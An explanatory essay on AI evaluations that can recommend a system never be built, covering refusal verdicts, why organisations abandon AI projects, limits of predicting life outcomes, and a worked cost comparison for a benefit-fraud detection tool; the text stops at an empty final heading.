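# Evaluations that can recommend an AI system never be built or deployed

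## What it means for an evaluation to be able to say no

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured examination that informs a decision about it. The evaluator may measure how often the system errs, check whether its errors fall more heavily on one group than another, or try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The decision is nearly always about how to deploy the system, including who gets it, with which safeguards, and after which repairs. The question of whether the system should exist at all comes up far less often, and testing for safe deployment does not settle it.

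In an interview in Princeton Engineering's *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused* (2021), the philosopher Annette Zimmermann discusses software, sold by several companies, that measures the distances between a person's facial features and returns a beauty score. One such tool included no dark-skinned faces in its ranking of the most beautiful people. An evaluator asking how to deploy it would report the bias and recommend better training data, and a corrected version might then pass. Zimmermann's main objection would remain, because she questions why anyone needs an automated measure of facial symmetry, and making the tool more accurate would not give a reason to need it.

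An evaluator who takes the question seriously keeps open the null option of not building a system, not deploying it, or withdrawing it. A refusal is the verdict that nobody should build the system, or that nobody should deploy it.

### The possible verdicts

Between a proposal and a system in general use there are several points at which an organisation can stop. The possible verdicts, in the order in which they usually come up, are:

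1. Do not build: the organisation turns the proposal down.
2. Stop training: it halts the stage in which the model learns from data, before the model is finished.
3. Keep unused: it finishes the system, and then nobody runs it.
4. Use internally only: its own staff use the system and outsiders do not.
5. Release to a few: selected outsiders get access.
6. Release to all.
7. Withdraw: it takes back a system that people already use.

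Not building a system, stopping its training, keeping it unused and withdrawing it are all refusals. Using it only inside the company is not a refusal, though it can look the same as keeping the system unused to outsiders, who get no access in either case. A model that staff run every day can leak data or damage the company's own systems even if nobody outside ever uses it.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) distinguish non-development, an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, its decision to stop building or using one. Abandonment can happen as early as data collection or after the system has gone into use. They point out that research on abandonment has mostly examined systems that were already deployed, so turning down a proposal, the cheapest way to refuse a system, is the least documented. They don't treat abandonment as good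 in itself, because it can prevent a useless or unethical system but can also end a well-designed one that ran into practical problems. To be useful, an evaluation must therefore be able to approve some systems and reject others.

### Not yet, not in this form, not for this purpose, never

An evaluator who refuses a system needs to state the scope of the refusal as well as its stage. People who say no to the same system often mean different things, and if the evaluator writes only "no", the developer can read it as "not yet".

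"Not yet" means that the evidence or the safeguards are inadequate today, but that some change could alter the verdict. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI released a version of its text-generating model GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and withheld the full model, which had about 1.5 billion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2021) says the delay was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adjust. OpenAI released the full model eight months later.

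A verdict of "not in this form" rejects a design but leaves open the possibility that another system could do the same task. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK government cancelled final school exams and used an algorithm to predict the grades. By Zimmermann's account in the Princeton Engineering interview, it lowered about 40 percent of them, and it did badly by strong students at recently improved schools because it relied on those schools' poor results from earlier years. Zimmermann thinks the tool would have been better with a way to register uncertainty about such schools, which is an objection to its form. The students who protested in the streets objected that nobody had given them a chance to prove themselves, and better statistics would not have addressed that complaint.

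The students were close to saying "not for this purpose", which allows a technology to exist but rules out a use. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach to software intended to recognise emotions. According to Sharma (2024), *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, the Act prohibits such software at work and in education but exempts its use to detect, prevent and investigate crime. The campaigners behind the ban had wanted it to be wider. They argued that the software depends on a discredited theory that outward expressions correspond uniformly to inner states. If they are right, the software cannot read the feelings of either employees or suspects, which supports a verdict of "never". Legislators reached a political compromise and enacted "not for this purpose" instead.

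A recommendation never to build or deploy a system can rest on one of two grounds. The first is that the system cannot work. Sharma calls systems whose task is fundamentally unachievable "Impossible AI". One example is detecting criminality from a face, where a better model would not help because criminality is not a valid human trait. The second ground is that nobody should build or use the system even if it works. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, took this position in a 1976 book quoted in *The Limits of Computation*. He allowed that computers might reach correct judicial or psychiatric decisions, but held that they still "ought not be given such tasks". The American Institute of Architects adopted a similar rule in 2020, when it barred members from designing execution chambers or cells meant for long solitary confinement. The decision followed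 a campaign whose organisers, according to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), held that good prison design is secondary when the people inside are unjustly imprisoned. Showing that a task can be done would defeat an objection based on impossibility, but not Weizenbaum's, because he already allowed that it might be possible.

### Five conditions for refusal

An organisation can print every one of these verdicts on a form and still be unable to reach a refusal. Whether it can depends on five conditions:

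1. The evaluation happens before the organisation has committed money and reputation.
2. Its comparators, the alternatives against which the evaluator judges the system, include having no system.
3. Some result, stated in advance, would mean no.
4. Someone has the power to act on that result.
5. The refusal holds until someone formally reopens it.

Failing any one of them is enough to rule out refusal in practice, however well the organisation meets the other four.

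An evaluation has a better chance of stopping a system if it starts early. Zimmermann urges designers to raise ethical and political questions as soon as design starts, not as a final formality, and warns against getting trapped by earlier choices. Once a product has a budget, a launch date and a senior sponsor, rejecting it also means faulting the people who approved it, and they are often the people reading the evaluation. Some faults also enter too early for late tests to catch. Chappidi and Singh note that fairness evaluations may not reveal problems that stem from how a team first formulated the task. Withdrawal comes after the organisation has spent the money, so the organisation has to fix a stopping rule, a condition under which use must halt, before launch, because afterwards it will be arguing about its own sunk costs.

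An evaluator who compares versions of a system only with one another will always choose one of them, even if they are all poor. Evaluators do sometimes ask about alternatives, but the question is easily skipped. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides an interview guide for the leaders of AI projects, which includes a question about the non-AI alternatives they considered. That question is among the "follow-up and optional" ones, which the interviewer asks if time permits.

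An evaluation also needs to state which result would mean "no", because asking whether to build a system is not enough. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposed questionnaire for AI projects, includes an item on whether the team will evaluate if building the system is the right approach. A team that plans to do so gets no further message. If the team will not, the project is given a "moderate modifiable risk factor", and a team that is unsure is advised to evaluate before going further. This is better than leaving the question out, but the consequences depend only on whether the team evaluates, not on what it finds. A team could answer yes, conclude that the system is the wrong approach, and still carry on. An evaluation can instead make "no" the default. Sharma cites Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, who hold that systems which predict individuals'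 futures in order to make decisions about them are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers must show why theirs is an exception. Under that rule, weak evidence counts against the system, whereas in most evaluations it leads to more testing.

A refusal is only advice unless the person making it has the power to act on it. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) observe in *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* that an engineer or student who flags a project as unacceptable typically has no say, because someone more senior makes the decision. Even an agency head with formal authority to refuse a system may not control the decision in practice. Chappidi and Singh point to interviews in which staff of US public agencies described outside organisations as a critical influence on whether they built or adopted AI tools.

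Durability is the easiest condition to forget, because a refusal looks complete on the day someone announces it. Police forces in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago shelved certain predictive policing systems, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Oakland and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing. A police department can quietly resume using a tool it shelved, for any reason, while a city has to lift a ban in public. If a sponsor can resubmit a rejected project every few months until a tired committee approves it, the committee can only delay it. There still has to be a way to reopen a refusal, since evidence changes and some refusals will be mistakes, but durability requires that someone decide to do so openly and on new grounds.

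### Early writing on refusing to build

Most of these conditions appear in work published between 2011 and 2024, but it is hard to find a stated result there that would oblige anyone to stop.

In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Baumer and Silberman (2011) asked researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, to value "the implication not to design" as much as implications for design. They offered three questions. The first is whether a low-tech or no-tech approach could do as well. Sensors can map the warm and cool parts of a vegetable garden, but so can a neighbour who has gardened there for years. The second is whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it addresses. Churchgoers in one study hesitated over a device for taking notes during services because they thought it might disturb their "inner stillness". The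 third is whether the technology solves a version of the problem that a computer can handle instead of the problem itself. A carbon calculator favours a hybrid car over a petrol one without counting the disposal of the battery, and does little to make anyone think of buying a bicycle. These questions work very well for comparing a system with no system, but Baumer and Silberman don't specify who should ask them or what answer would be decisive. They wanted a more reflective conversation among designers, and told those designers to keep building.

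By January 2020 the subject had become political. Campaigners were pressing for moratoria (temporary bans) on facial recognition, and people were protesting under the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt against the sale of digital technologies. Barocas and colleagues organised a discussion that month in Barcelona at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. ACM FAT*'s *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (2020) lists a 90-minute plenary with speakers from Facebook, OpenAI and Google's Jigsaw unit alongside academics and critics of the industry. The organisers asked, without offering answers, who gets to decide whether a project goes forward and, when a moratorium ends, whether the aim was to reject the technology completely or to halt it until rules were in place.

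Zimmermann's essay "Stop Building Bad AI" appeared in Boston Review in 2021. According to the summary of a later interview, *The algorithmic is political* (2024), the essay asked whether to use AI in a given domain at all, and challenged the common assumption that steady deployment and improvement will benefit everyone. The Stanford report on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many different tasks), also published in 2021, has a short passage headed "When not to build". It argues that refusing to build is not the same as doing nothing, and that the choice need not be binary, because researchers can also change which problems they work on. A community may reasonably keep an existing method that a model outperforms if it cares more about human contact or about understanding how decisions are made.

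The passage also answers the most common objection to refusing, which is that someone else will build the system anyway, and probably a worse one. Its first answer appeals to integrity: it matters whether we are the ones who build the bad model. That gives an engineer a reason to decline, but it doesn't help the people harmed if a competitor goes ahead. The better answer is that a company that builds the most effective version of a dubious model makes it harder for its rivals to hold back. This makes refusal a collective problem, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* found AI poorly equipped for it in 2021. The field lacked widely accepted professional oaths or official ethics review, and it had no regulator like the one that approves drugs in the United States.

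*Evaluating Refusal* (Abramovich and Ma, 2024) argues that evaluations of generative AI "presuppose the continued development of generative systems". On its account, these evaluations adjust a small part of the development process, favour technical experts over the people affected, and may placate critics who want larger changes. Abramovich and Ma want evaluators to examine the long-term goals of these systems and their effects on people who do not use them. By refusal they mostly mean something that people with little power do, often without any recognised right to do it, rather than an official verdict. The paper is a few pages of theory and, as they acknowledge, examines no particular framework in detail, so its criticism of current evaluations does not rest on a survey of them. They also concede that making room for refusal could block valuable uses of the technology, so they ask evaluators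 to include it without ranking it above everything else.

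## What stops AI projects in practice

Organisations do stop AI projects, but they seldom seem to do so because a formal evaluation recommended it. The most direct evidence on their reasons comes from Chappidi and Singh, who reviewed the literature, examined stopped systems in a public database of AI incidents, and surveyed people who build or commission AI. Ethical concerns are the most common reason in the database but rank fifth out of six in the survey. The database and the survey cover different kinds of project, and neither includes many that were rejected at the start.

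### Six kinds of reason

For the review, Chappidi and Singh searched academic databases and the web, taking in journalism, industry reports and civil-society guides as well as research papers. They found 48 relevant sources, added 32 by following citations, and added another 80 through targeted searches. They sorted the reasons for stopping into six categories:

- **Ethical concerns:** discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation, misuse, job losses or environmental damage.
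- **Stakeholder feedback:** objections from users, employees, outside experts or the people affected, whether or not the organisation asked for them.
- **Development problems:** the team cannot measure what it wants to predict, cannot obtain or label the data, or ends up with a model that performs badly or that nobody uses.
- **Organisational dynamics:** priorities change, no senior leader backs the project, or customers do not want it.
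- **Resource constraints:** money, time, computing power or expertise runs short, or buying a product turns out to be cheaper.
- **Legal and regulatory concerns:** data protection, sector rules, liability or intellectual property.

The categories overlap, especially stakeholder feedback, since stakeholders usually object to something covered by another category. Chappidi and Singh count it separately for cases where an organisation took a concern seriously only after stakeholders pressed it. The list is a guide to what can stop a project, so they then looked at real cases to find out what does in practice.

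### Stopping in public

The AIAAIC Repository is a crowdsourced record of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. It had 2,109 entries when Chappidi and Singh consulted it in October 2025. They searched the field that describes how the responsible organisation reacted for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 candidates. They discarded 52 because the incident did not concern an AI system, or the organisation had only modified the system or had later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems. Organisations had stopped 77 (85 percent) after deployment, about 5 percent at the proposal stage and about 5 percent during a pilot.

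Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, and bias and privacy were each a factor in 41. Chappidi and Singh had to infer these reasons from public reports, which can be unreliable about motives. Critics attacked Alpaca, a Stanford language model, for producing misinformation, but the university's spokesperson cited only the cost of maintaining it.

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, had already traced how public stops of this kind come about. They studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted gone, of which organisations had abandoned 24 and were still using 16. The path to abandonment usually ran through six phases, though some cases skipped phases or went back over them:

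1. **Discovery:** people learn that the system exists, or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before a report made it public.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and home-care nurses estimated how a proposed algorithm for allocating care would affect 1,200 patients.
3. **Dissemination:** critics publicise what they have found. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years, and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story.
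4. **Dialogue:** the owner responds, or refuses to. An executive at the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation.
5. **Decision:** the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces the issue.
6. **Death:** the organisation winds the system down. Most owners let its past decisions stand, so that rejected job applicants, for example, got no second look.

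Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems. Going to court took years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on outside experts to win a settlement. Consumer products were abandoned faster than government systems used on people who did not know about them. A stand-alone chatbot was also easier to drop than an algorithm that other procedures depended on. When Arkansas lost in court over its algorithm for allocating home care, officials had to scramble to set up another way of assessing people.

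In these cases, outsiders evaluated the systems, usually after deployment and with less access than the owners had. Their audits were decisive in several withdrawals of facial recognition, but outside auditing is a slow and expensive way to reach a conclusion the owner could have reached before launch. Its effects may also not last. After Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing product, the company changed its name to Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

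Johnson and colleagues' study does not independently confirm that ethics is what stops AI projects. They counted only decisions made because of actual or potential harm, which excludes projects that ran out of money, and they drew some of their cases from the same AIAAIC Repository. They also suspect that organisations had motives that public sources did not mention, such as shareholder pressure or poor financial projections.

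### Stopping inside organisations

The survey by Chappidi and Singh gives more direct evidence of those motives. They recruited practitioners through professional networks and workshops and kept 28 usable responses. These described 12 abandoned projects, 5 that went ahead although the respondents thought they should have stopped, and 23 that the respondents considered justified.

Only one of the 12 abandoned projects reached deployment. Six ended before the team started building a model: one while the team was formulating the problem, three while it was turning the problem into a measurable task, and two during data collection. Three more ended when the team evaluated the model, and two at retraining. Both the timing and the reasons differed from those in the database.

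| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45–48 (49–53%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | 37–38 (41–42%) | 1 (6%) |
| Development problems | 23–26 (25–29%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational dynamics | 3–10 (3–11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Resource constraints | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

A case can have several reasons. Ranges appear where Chappidi and Singh give different counts in their text and summary table. The survey column includes the five projects that continued.

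The survey has so few cases that its percentages are rough, but the individual projects are informative. One team wanted to use clustering, which sorts data into groups, to identify high-risk labour operations. It stopped while still defining the task because it could not measure its target or obtain ground truth (a reliable record of the right answers), it had concerns about discrimination and privacy, and stakeholders advised against building the system. Two other teams also lacked ground truth but gave up only at retraining or evaluation, after doing work that an earlier check might have spared them. A member of one of these two teams said it realised that a colleague's chosen method "was not scientifically rigorous".

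Five projects in the survey went ahead despite the kinds of faults that had ended others. They included a tool for detecting public-health outbreaks and one for extracting details from leases. None of the five respondents cited an ethical concern. They complained about development problems, resources, organisational dynamics and stakeholder feedback. The respondent on the lease project had warned that the model would invent details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". A fault that stops one project therefore may not stop another. Because both studies look mainly at projects that stopped, they cannot show how much any given fault raises the odds that a project will stop.

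Most respondents described no set process for deciding whether to continue a project. In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) describe more fully how agencies decide without one. They interviewed 16 staff at three US public agencies, having approached 19, and most interviewees wanted their agency to use more AI.

At one agency, developers built a risk-scoring tool to help staff screen reports of child maltreatment, but the agency never deployed it because one director objected. According to the development team's manager, the director belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent, and doubted that the algorithm would have treated the director's own family well. The manager believed it would have rated the family as very low risk. An evaluator could have tested this by scoring similar families, although the result would not have settled whether staff should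 use a score at all. A different director might have approved the tool on the same evidence.

Some agency staff said attorneys had advised them not to build a decision tool because its output might help someone suing the agency. That reason for stopping protects the agency but has little to do with whether the tool would help families. One leader admitted to avoiding the attorneys because, in the leader's view, they considered only the risks.

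Frontline workers had much less say. Managers tended to attribute workers' doubts to misunderstanding and tried to convince them of the tools' value. The workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had more practical objections, such as the effort of entering data consistently enough for the model to work. Agencies usually consulted workers at the pilot stage, after the developers had chosen what the model would predict. One worker said colleagues were completing the steps of the pilot without really assessing the tool.

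Buying a system weakens an agency's position further. City staff noticed that a purchased tool for rating road conditions was steering investment towards wealthy neighbourhoods, and the vendor refused to explain the scores because the information was proprietary. Staff also said that vendors often added AI features to existing products through software updates without telling the city, which leaves the city with no proposal to refuse.

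### The missing record of early refusals

A project that a committee rejects at its first meeting harms nobody and gives journalists nothing to report, so it will almost never appear in an incident database, whereas a system that wrongly accuses people of fraud for years very likely will. The finding that 85 percent of the database cases ended after deployment therefore describes the failures that became public, and does not show that organisations usually wait until deployment to stop a project.

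The same filter probably inflates the share of ethical reasons, because outsiders can see discriminatory results but not internal budget discussions. The 91 abandoned systems make up about 4 percent of the database's entries, but this is not a refusal rate, because the database collects incidents and controversies rather than sampling all the AI projects that organisations have considered.

The survey reaches further back, but its 12 abandoned projects come from volunteers, who were more willing to describe projects that continued. Even in this survey, hardly any projects were stopped before development began. Other counts also start from known cancellations. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), for example, identified 61 cases in which automated decision systems in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States were cancelled or paused. Without a matching count of proposals,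 this evidence can't show whether early refusal is routine or almost unheard of. Researchers would need something like a register of refusals to find out, or to check whether the rejected projects deserved rejection.

### What an evaluator should collect

An evaluator who looks only for ethical harm will miss most of the reasons the projects in the survey ended. The file should also cover whether anyone can measure the target, what the data and labels will cost, who will maintain the system, whether staff will use it, and whether a senior sponsor will still support it after launch. Poor performance alone can be reason enough to refuse a system. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system for more than two years before discovering that over 90 percent of the cases it flagged were false. Checking a sample of flagged cases before launch would probably have revealed grounds to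 refuse it.

Most responsible-AI toolkits assume that somebody has already decided to build the system, according to Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) in *The Situate AI Guidebook*. They worked with 32 agency staff and community advocates to draw up 132 questions to discuss before that decision. One is what evidence there is that the problem exists and that technology could remedy it. Another is what new problems the tool would cause elsewhere if it worked perfectly. The guidebook deliberately avoids yes-or-no questions so that staff do not treat it as a compliance form. That should make for a better discussion, but an agency would still have to decide which answers would end the project.

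Evaluators should also record each reason for stopping separately. Many survey respondents expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". If the only recorded objection to a discriminatory system is that it costs too much, a larger budget would remove it. Evaluators should treat lost sponsorship with similar care, because it is good evidence that nobody will maintain a system but only weak evidence that the system is a bad idea.

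Chappidi and Singh suggest using cost as an argument against ethically risky systems, because an organisation that has to spell out the cost of collecting data and maintaining such a system may drop it. This could work well with managers whom an ethical argument would not persuade, but only when the risky system is also expensive. A cheap system that does harm would pass a cost review, so the case against it would have to rest on the harm.

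## Comparing a proposed system with not building it

To judge whether an AI system is worth building, an evaluator has to ask what would happen without it. This is harder when a proposal names the technology before the problem, as proposals often do. For example, a benefits office might ask for "an AI fraud detector" when its problem is that it pays claims it should refuse. The first step is to describe that problem without mentioning any technology, including how many such claims there are, what they cost, and how the office knows. The office can then also consider other remedies, such as rewriting a confusing form that leads honest people to make false statements.

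The second step is to list the comparators. The benefits office has at least four:

- No action: it pays claims without checking them.
- Current practice: it carries on with whatever checks it makes now.
- A simple rule: clerks check every claim that meets a short written test, such as a bank account that appears on another claim.
- More staff: the office keeps its present methods and hires people to apply them more widely.

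Taking no action differs from continuing current practice whenever an organisation already does something about the problem. Some impact-assessment laws require a formal no-action option, while many evaluations compare the new system only with the present one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, for instance, has assessors ask whether AI brings a net benefit over the status quo. On organisational feasibility, they give the lowest grade, "Lagging", to a system that does worse than the status quo on every relevant dimension. The test is useful, but a system can pass it simply because the status quo is very poor.

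Next, the office sets a numerical target that the system could fail to meet. "Reduce fraud" is too vague, because a tool that catches one extra fraud a year would meet it. The office needs to say how many of the tool's accusations must be correct, and at what cost. The fourth step is to check whether any system could meet that target. This check comes before counting harms, because a system that cannot do its job has no benefit to weigh against them.

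### Tasks that cannot succeed

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticised critics and regulators for repeatedly skipping this check, arguing over whether systems were fair or explainable while assuming that they worked. The paper examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which failed technology had caused harm, and sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product could do. In one case, New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent. In another, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams taken by foreign students in the UK, and classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results but started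 cancelling visas anyway. Experts' later estimates of the method's error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent.

Models have improved a great deal since 2021, so developers could probably avoid many of those engineering failures now. But better models do not help with an impossible task. Some tasks are impossible in concept, like reading criminality from a face, and others are impossible in practice because nobody has the data. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in the second group because they would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but police records depend on which victims report crimes and where officers patrol. They concede that arguments about impossibility can rest on contested philosophical grounds, which makes them hard to use in practice. An evaluator will usually make more progress by asking what record would show that a prediction had been right.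 If no such record exists, nobody can measure the target, and the evaluation can stop.

More often, a record exists but measures something else. Optum's ImpactPro, a tool that helps to choose patients for a high-risk health programme, was meant to identify medical need but predicted healthcare costs. These differ where people have unequal access to care, because a sick person who cannot get treatment costs little. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, list this mismatch among seven flaws of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. They examined eight widely used systems, covering bail, child protection, hiring, student support, lending, suicide prevention, healthcare and life insurance, and found the flaws widespread. They base their presumption that such systems are illegitimate on this evidence. They chose the eight systems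 for their importance, so the flaws may not be as widespread in more modest tools.

### The Fragile Families contest and its successors

A target that can be measured may still be hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test of this, a 2017 contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, whether the household had been evicted, whether it had suffered material hardship, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the main caregiver had taken job training. The organisers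 showed teams the outcomes for half the families and scored them on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

The score was R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports a best score of 0.03 for layoffs. A model with only four variables did slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the entries. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer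 to one another than to the actual outcomes, so the choice of method was probably not what limited their accuracy.

Six outcomes are too few to support a general claim about human lives. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were far more predictable, including the caregiver's marital status (0.63), the teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But the median gain over a regression on a single variable was only 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was 0.06. This small gain matters more to an evaluator than the low scores, because it means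 a simple rule would often have done about as well.

Predictions may be poor because the sample is too small. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In the Netherlands, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used official registers covering about 6 million people, and others used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382. Models were scored from 0 to 1 on F1, which combines the share of people who had a child that the model identified with the share of its positive predictions that were right. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey group, which raises its score, but the register model still did no better when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. A large language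 model and a transformer trained on life histories each scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees.

A model that used only people's own statements about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64 on the survey. Asking people should be one of the comparators wherever they are likely to answer honestly, though it would help little with detecting benefit fraud. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that even a model with all the relevant facts would score between 0.86 and 0.96. By that estimate, better data and methods could improve predictions a lot but could not make them perfect.

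The best evidence on the other side is *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans to predict the next event in a person's life. The model predicted the right kind of event 61.6 percent of the time, against 58.2 percent for the best conventional method, and got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, against 15.0 percent. The gain in timing is large, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the limits found in 2020 are permanent. Still, some of these events follow almost automatically from the one before, as the end of military service follows its start. Predicting the next event is also easier than predicting which of an agency's families will face eviction.

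None of these studies can settle whether a particular tool should be built. Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead, whereas social services often need a forecast for the next few weeks or months, which is probably easier. Agencies may also have larger datasets, though often with less detail on each person. Salganik and colleagues advised policymakers to check, in their own setting, whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the decision, whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert, and whether any improvement is worth the extra cost. The later results make this good advice for any agency, and the case for building a model is incomplete until its developer has compared it with a simple one.

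### From a prediction to a useful action

A prediction is useful only if someone makes a better decision because of it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on healthcare AI, explains why an improved model may change nothing. A hospital with room for nearly everyone will treat the same patients however precisely it ranks them. The same ranking could matter a great deal in an intensive care unit that is short of beds. A decision based on a prediction can also change the outcome that was predicted. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail for defendants who seem likely to reoffend can make them more likely to do so.

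Sometimes the useful action does not require predictions about individuals. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Perdomo and colleagues (2025) on Wisconsin schools, where early warning systems could deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals is better than targeting whole groups, such as neighbourhoods, only if inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high.

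The alternative that proposals most often leave out is probably hiring more staff. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare better prediction with wider screening for agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. They divide the gain from screening a few more people by the gain from predicting a little better. If this ratio is 2, screening more people is the better investment as long as it costs less than twice as much as improving prediction. In their model, the ratio is at least 1 across most of the range in which real systems operate, and data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers fitted the same pattern.

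Suppose an agency wants to find the neediest 20 percent of people and can screen 20 percent of the population. According to the formula, random screening would find 20 percent of those in need. Screening with a weak model, with an R² of 0.05, would find about 29 percent, and a model with an R² of 0.2 would raise that to about 41 percent. If the agency kept the weak model and screened twice as many people, it would find about 52 percent.

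The weak model in that example still does much better than chance, so a low R² is not enough reason to reject a system that only offers people help. But the formula assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That assumption fails for a fraud investigation, which harms every person wrongly flagged at least a little.

### A worked example: checking benefit claims

A hypothetical office receives 10,000 benefit claims a year, of which 200 are fraudulent. It recovers 1,500 for each fraud it catches. Checking a claim costs 200, and wrongly flagging an honest claimant does harm that the office values at 300. The office currently checks 500 claims at random. A vendor offers an AI tool that costs 60,000 a year to run, flags 500 claims and catches 120 frauds. A clerk suggests a simple rule that would cost 5,000 a year, flag 300 claims and catch 100 frauds.

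| Option | Flagged | Frauds caught | Recovered | Cost of checks | Harm from wrongful flags | Running cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 500 | 120 | 180,000 | 100,000 | 114,000 | 60,000 | −94,000 |
| Random checks (current practice) | 500 | 10 | 15,000 | 100,000 | 147,000 | 0 | −232,000 |
| Simple rule | 300 | 100 | 150,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 5,000 | +25,000 |
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

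The vendor can truthfully say that the tool catches twelve times as many frauds as the current system and leaves the office 138,000 better off. An evaluator who compared the tool only with current practice would approve it, even though the office would do better to stop checking altogether, and better still to adopt the clerk's rule. Hiring more staff to make random checks would add to the losses, since each random check loses 464 on average.

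Before speaking to any vendor, the office could have calculated what share of a tool's flags must be correct for it to break even. A correct flag brings in 1,500 less the 200 for the check, a gain of 1,300, and a wrong one loses 500, so flags break even when about 28 percent of them are correct. Only 24 percent of the tool's flags are correct, so it would lose money even if it were free. For the rule, the figure is 33 percent. A redesigned tool might do better by flagging only the most suspicious claims, but if it flagged 300, as the rule does, it would have to catch 131 of the 200 frauds to come out ahead of the rule. The vendor would then have a target to meet, and the office would have a reason to refuse the tool if it fell short.

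The figure of 300 for the harm of a wrongful flag is the least certain number in the table. The tool would be better than no checks if the harm were below about 53 per person, and the rule would be better than no checks if it were below 425. The tool is worse than the rule whatever the figure, because it makes more false accusations and would bring in less even if they did no harm.

A single total also doesn't show who is harmed. The harm falls on honest claimants and does not appear in the office's accounts, where the tool produces a surplus of 20,000. A manager who looks only at the budget would see a modest success. The harm is also unlikely to be spread evenly. An average of 300 could mean a few anxious weeks for most people and ruin for one or two. Raji and colleagues describe the case of Brian Russell, one of more than 20,000 people whom Michigan's system falsely flagged for unemployment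 fraud. He had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear the charges. The office should therefore report the worst likely cases alongside the average, and say which groups they would affect.

The table also leaves out deterrence. If people know that nobody checks claims, more of them may cheat, and "no checks" would then be worth less than zero. Suppose each fraud the office prevents saves 1,500. The tool would have to deter 63 frauds a year to match an office with no checks and no deterrent effect. To match the rule, it would have to deter 80 more than the rule does. An evaluator can ask the vendor for evidence of an effect that large. Deterrence may also keep honest people who need the money from applying, because they don't want to risk being accused.

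### What refusal costs

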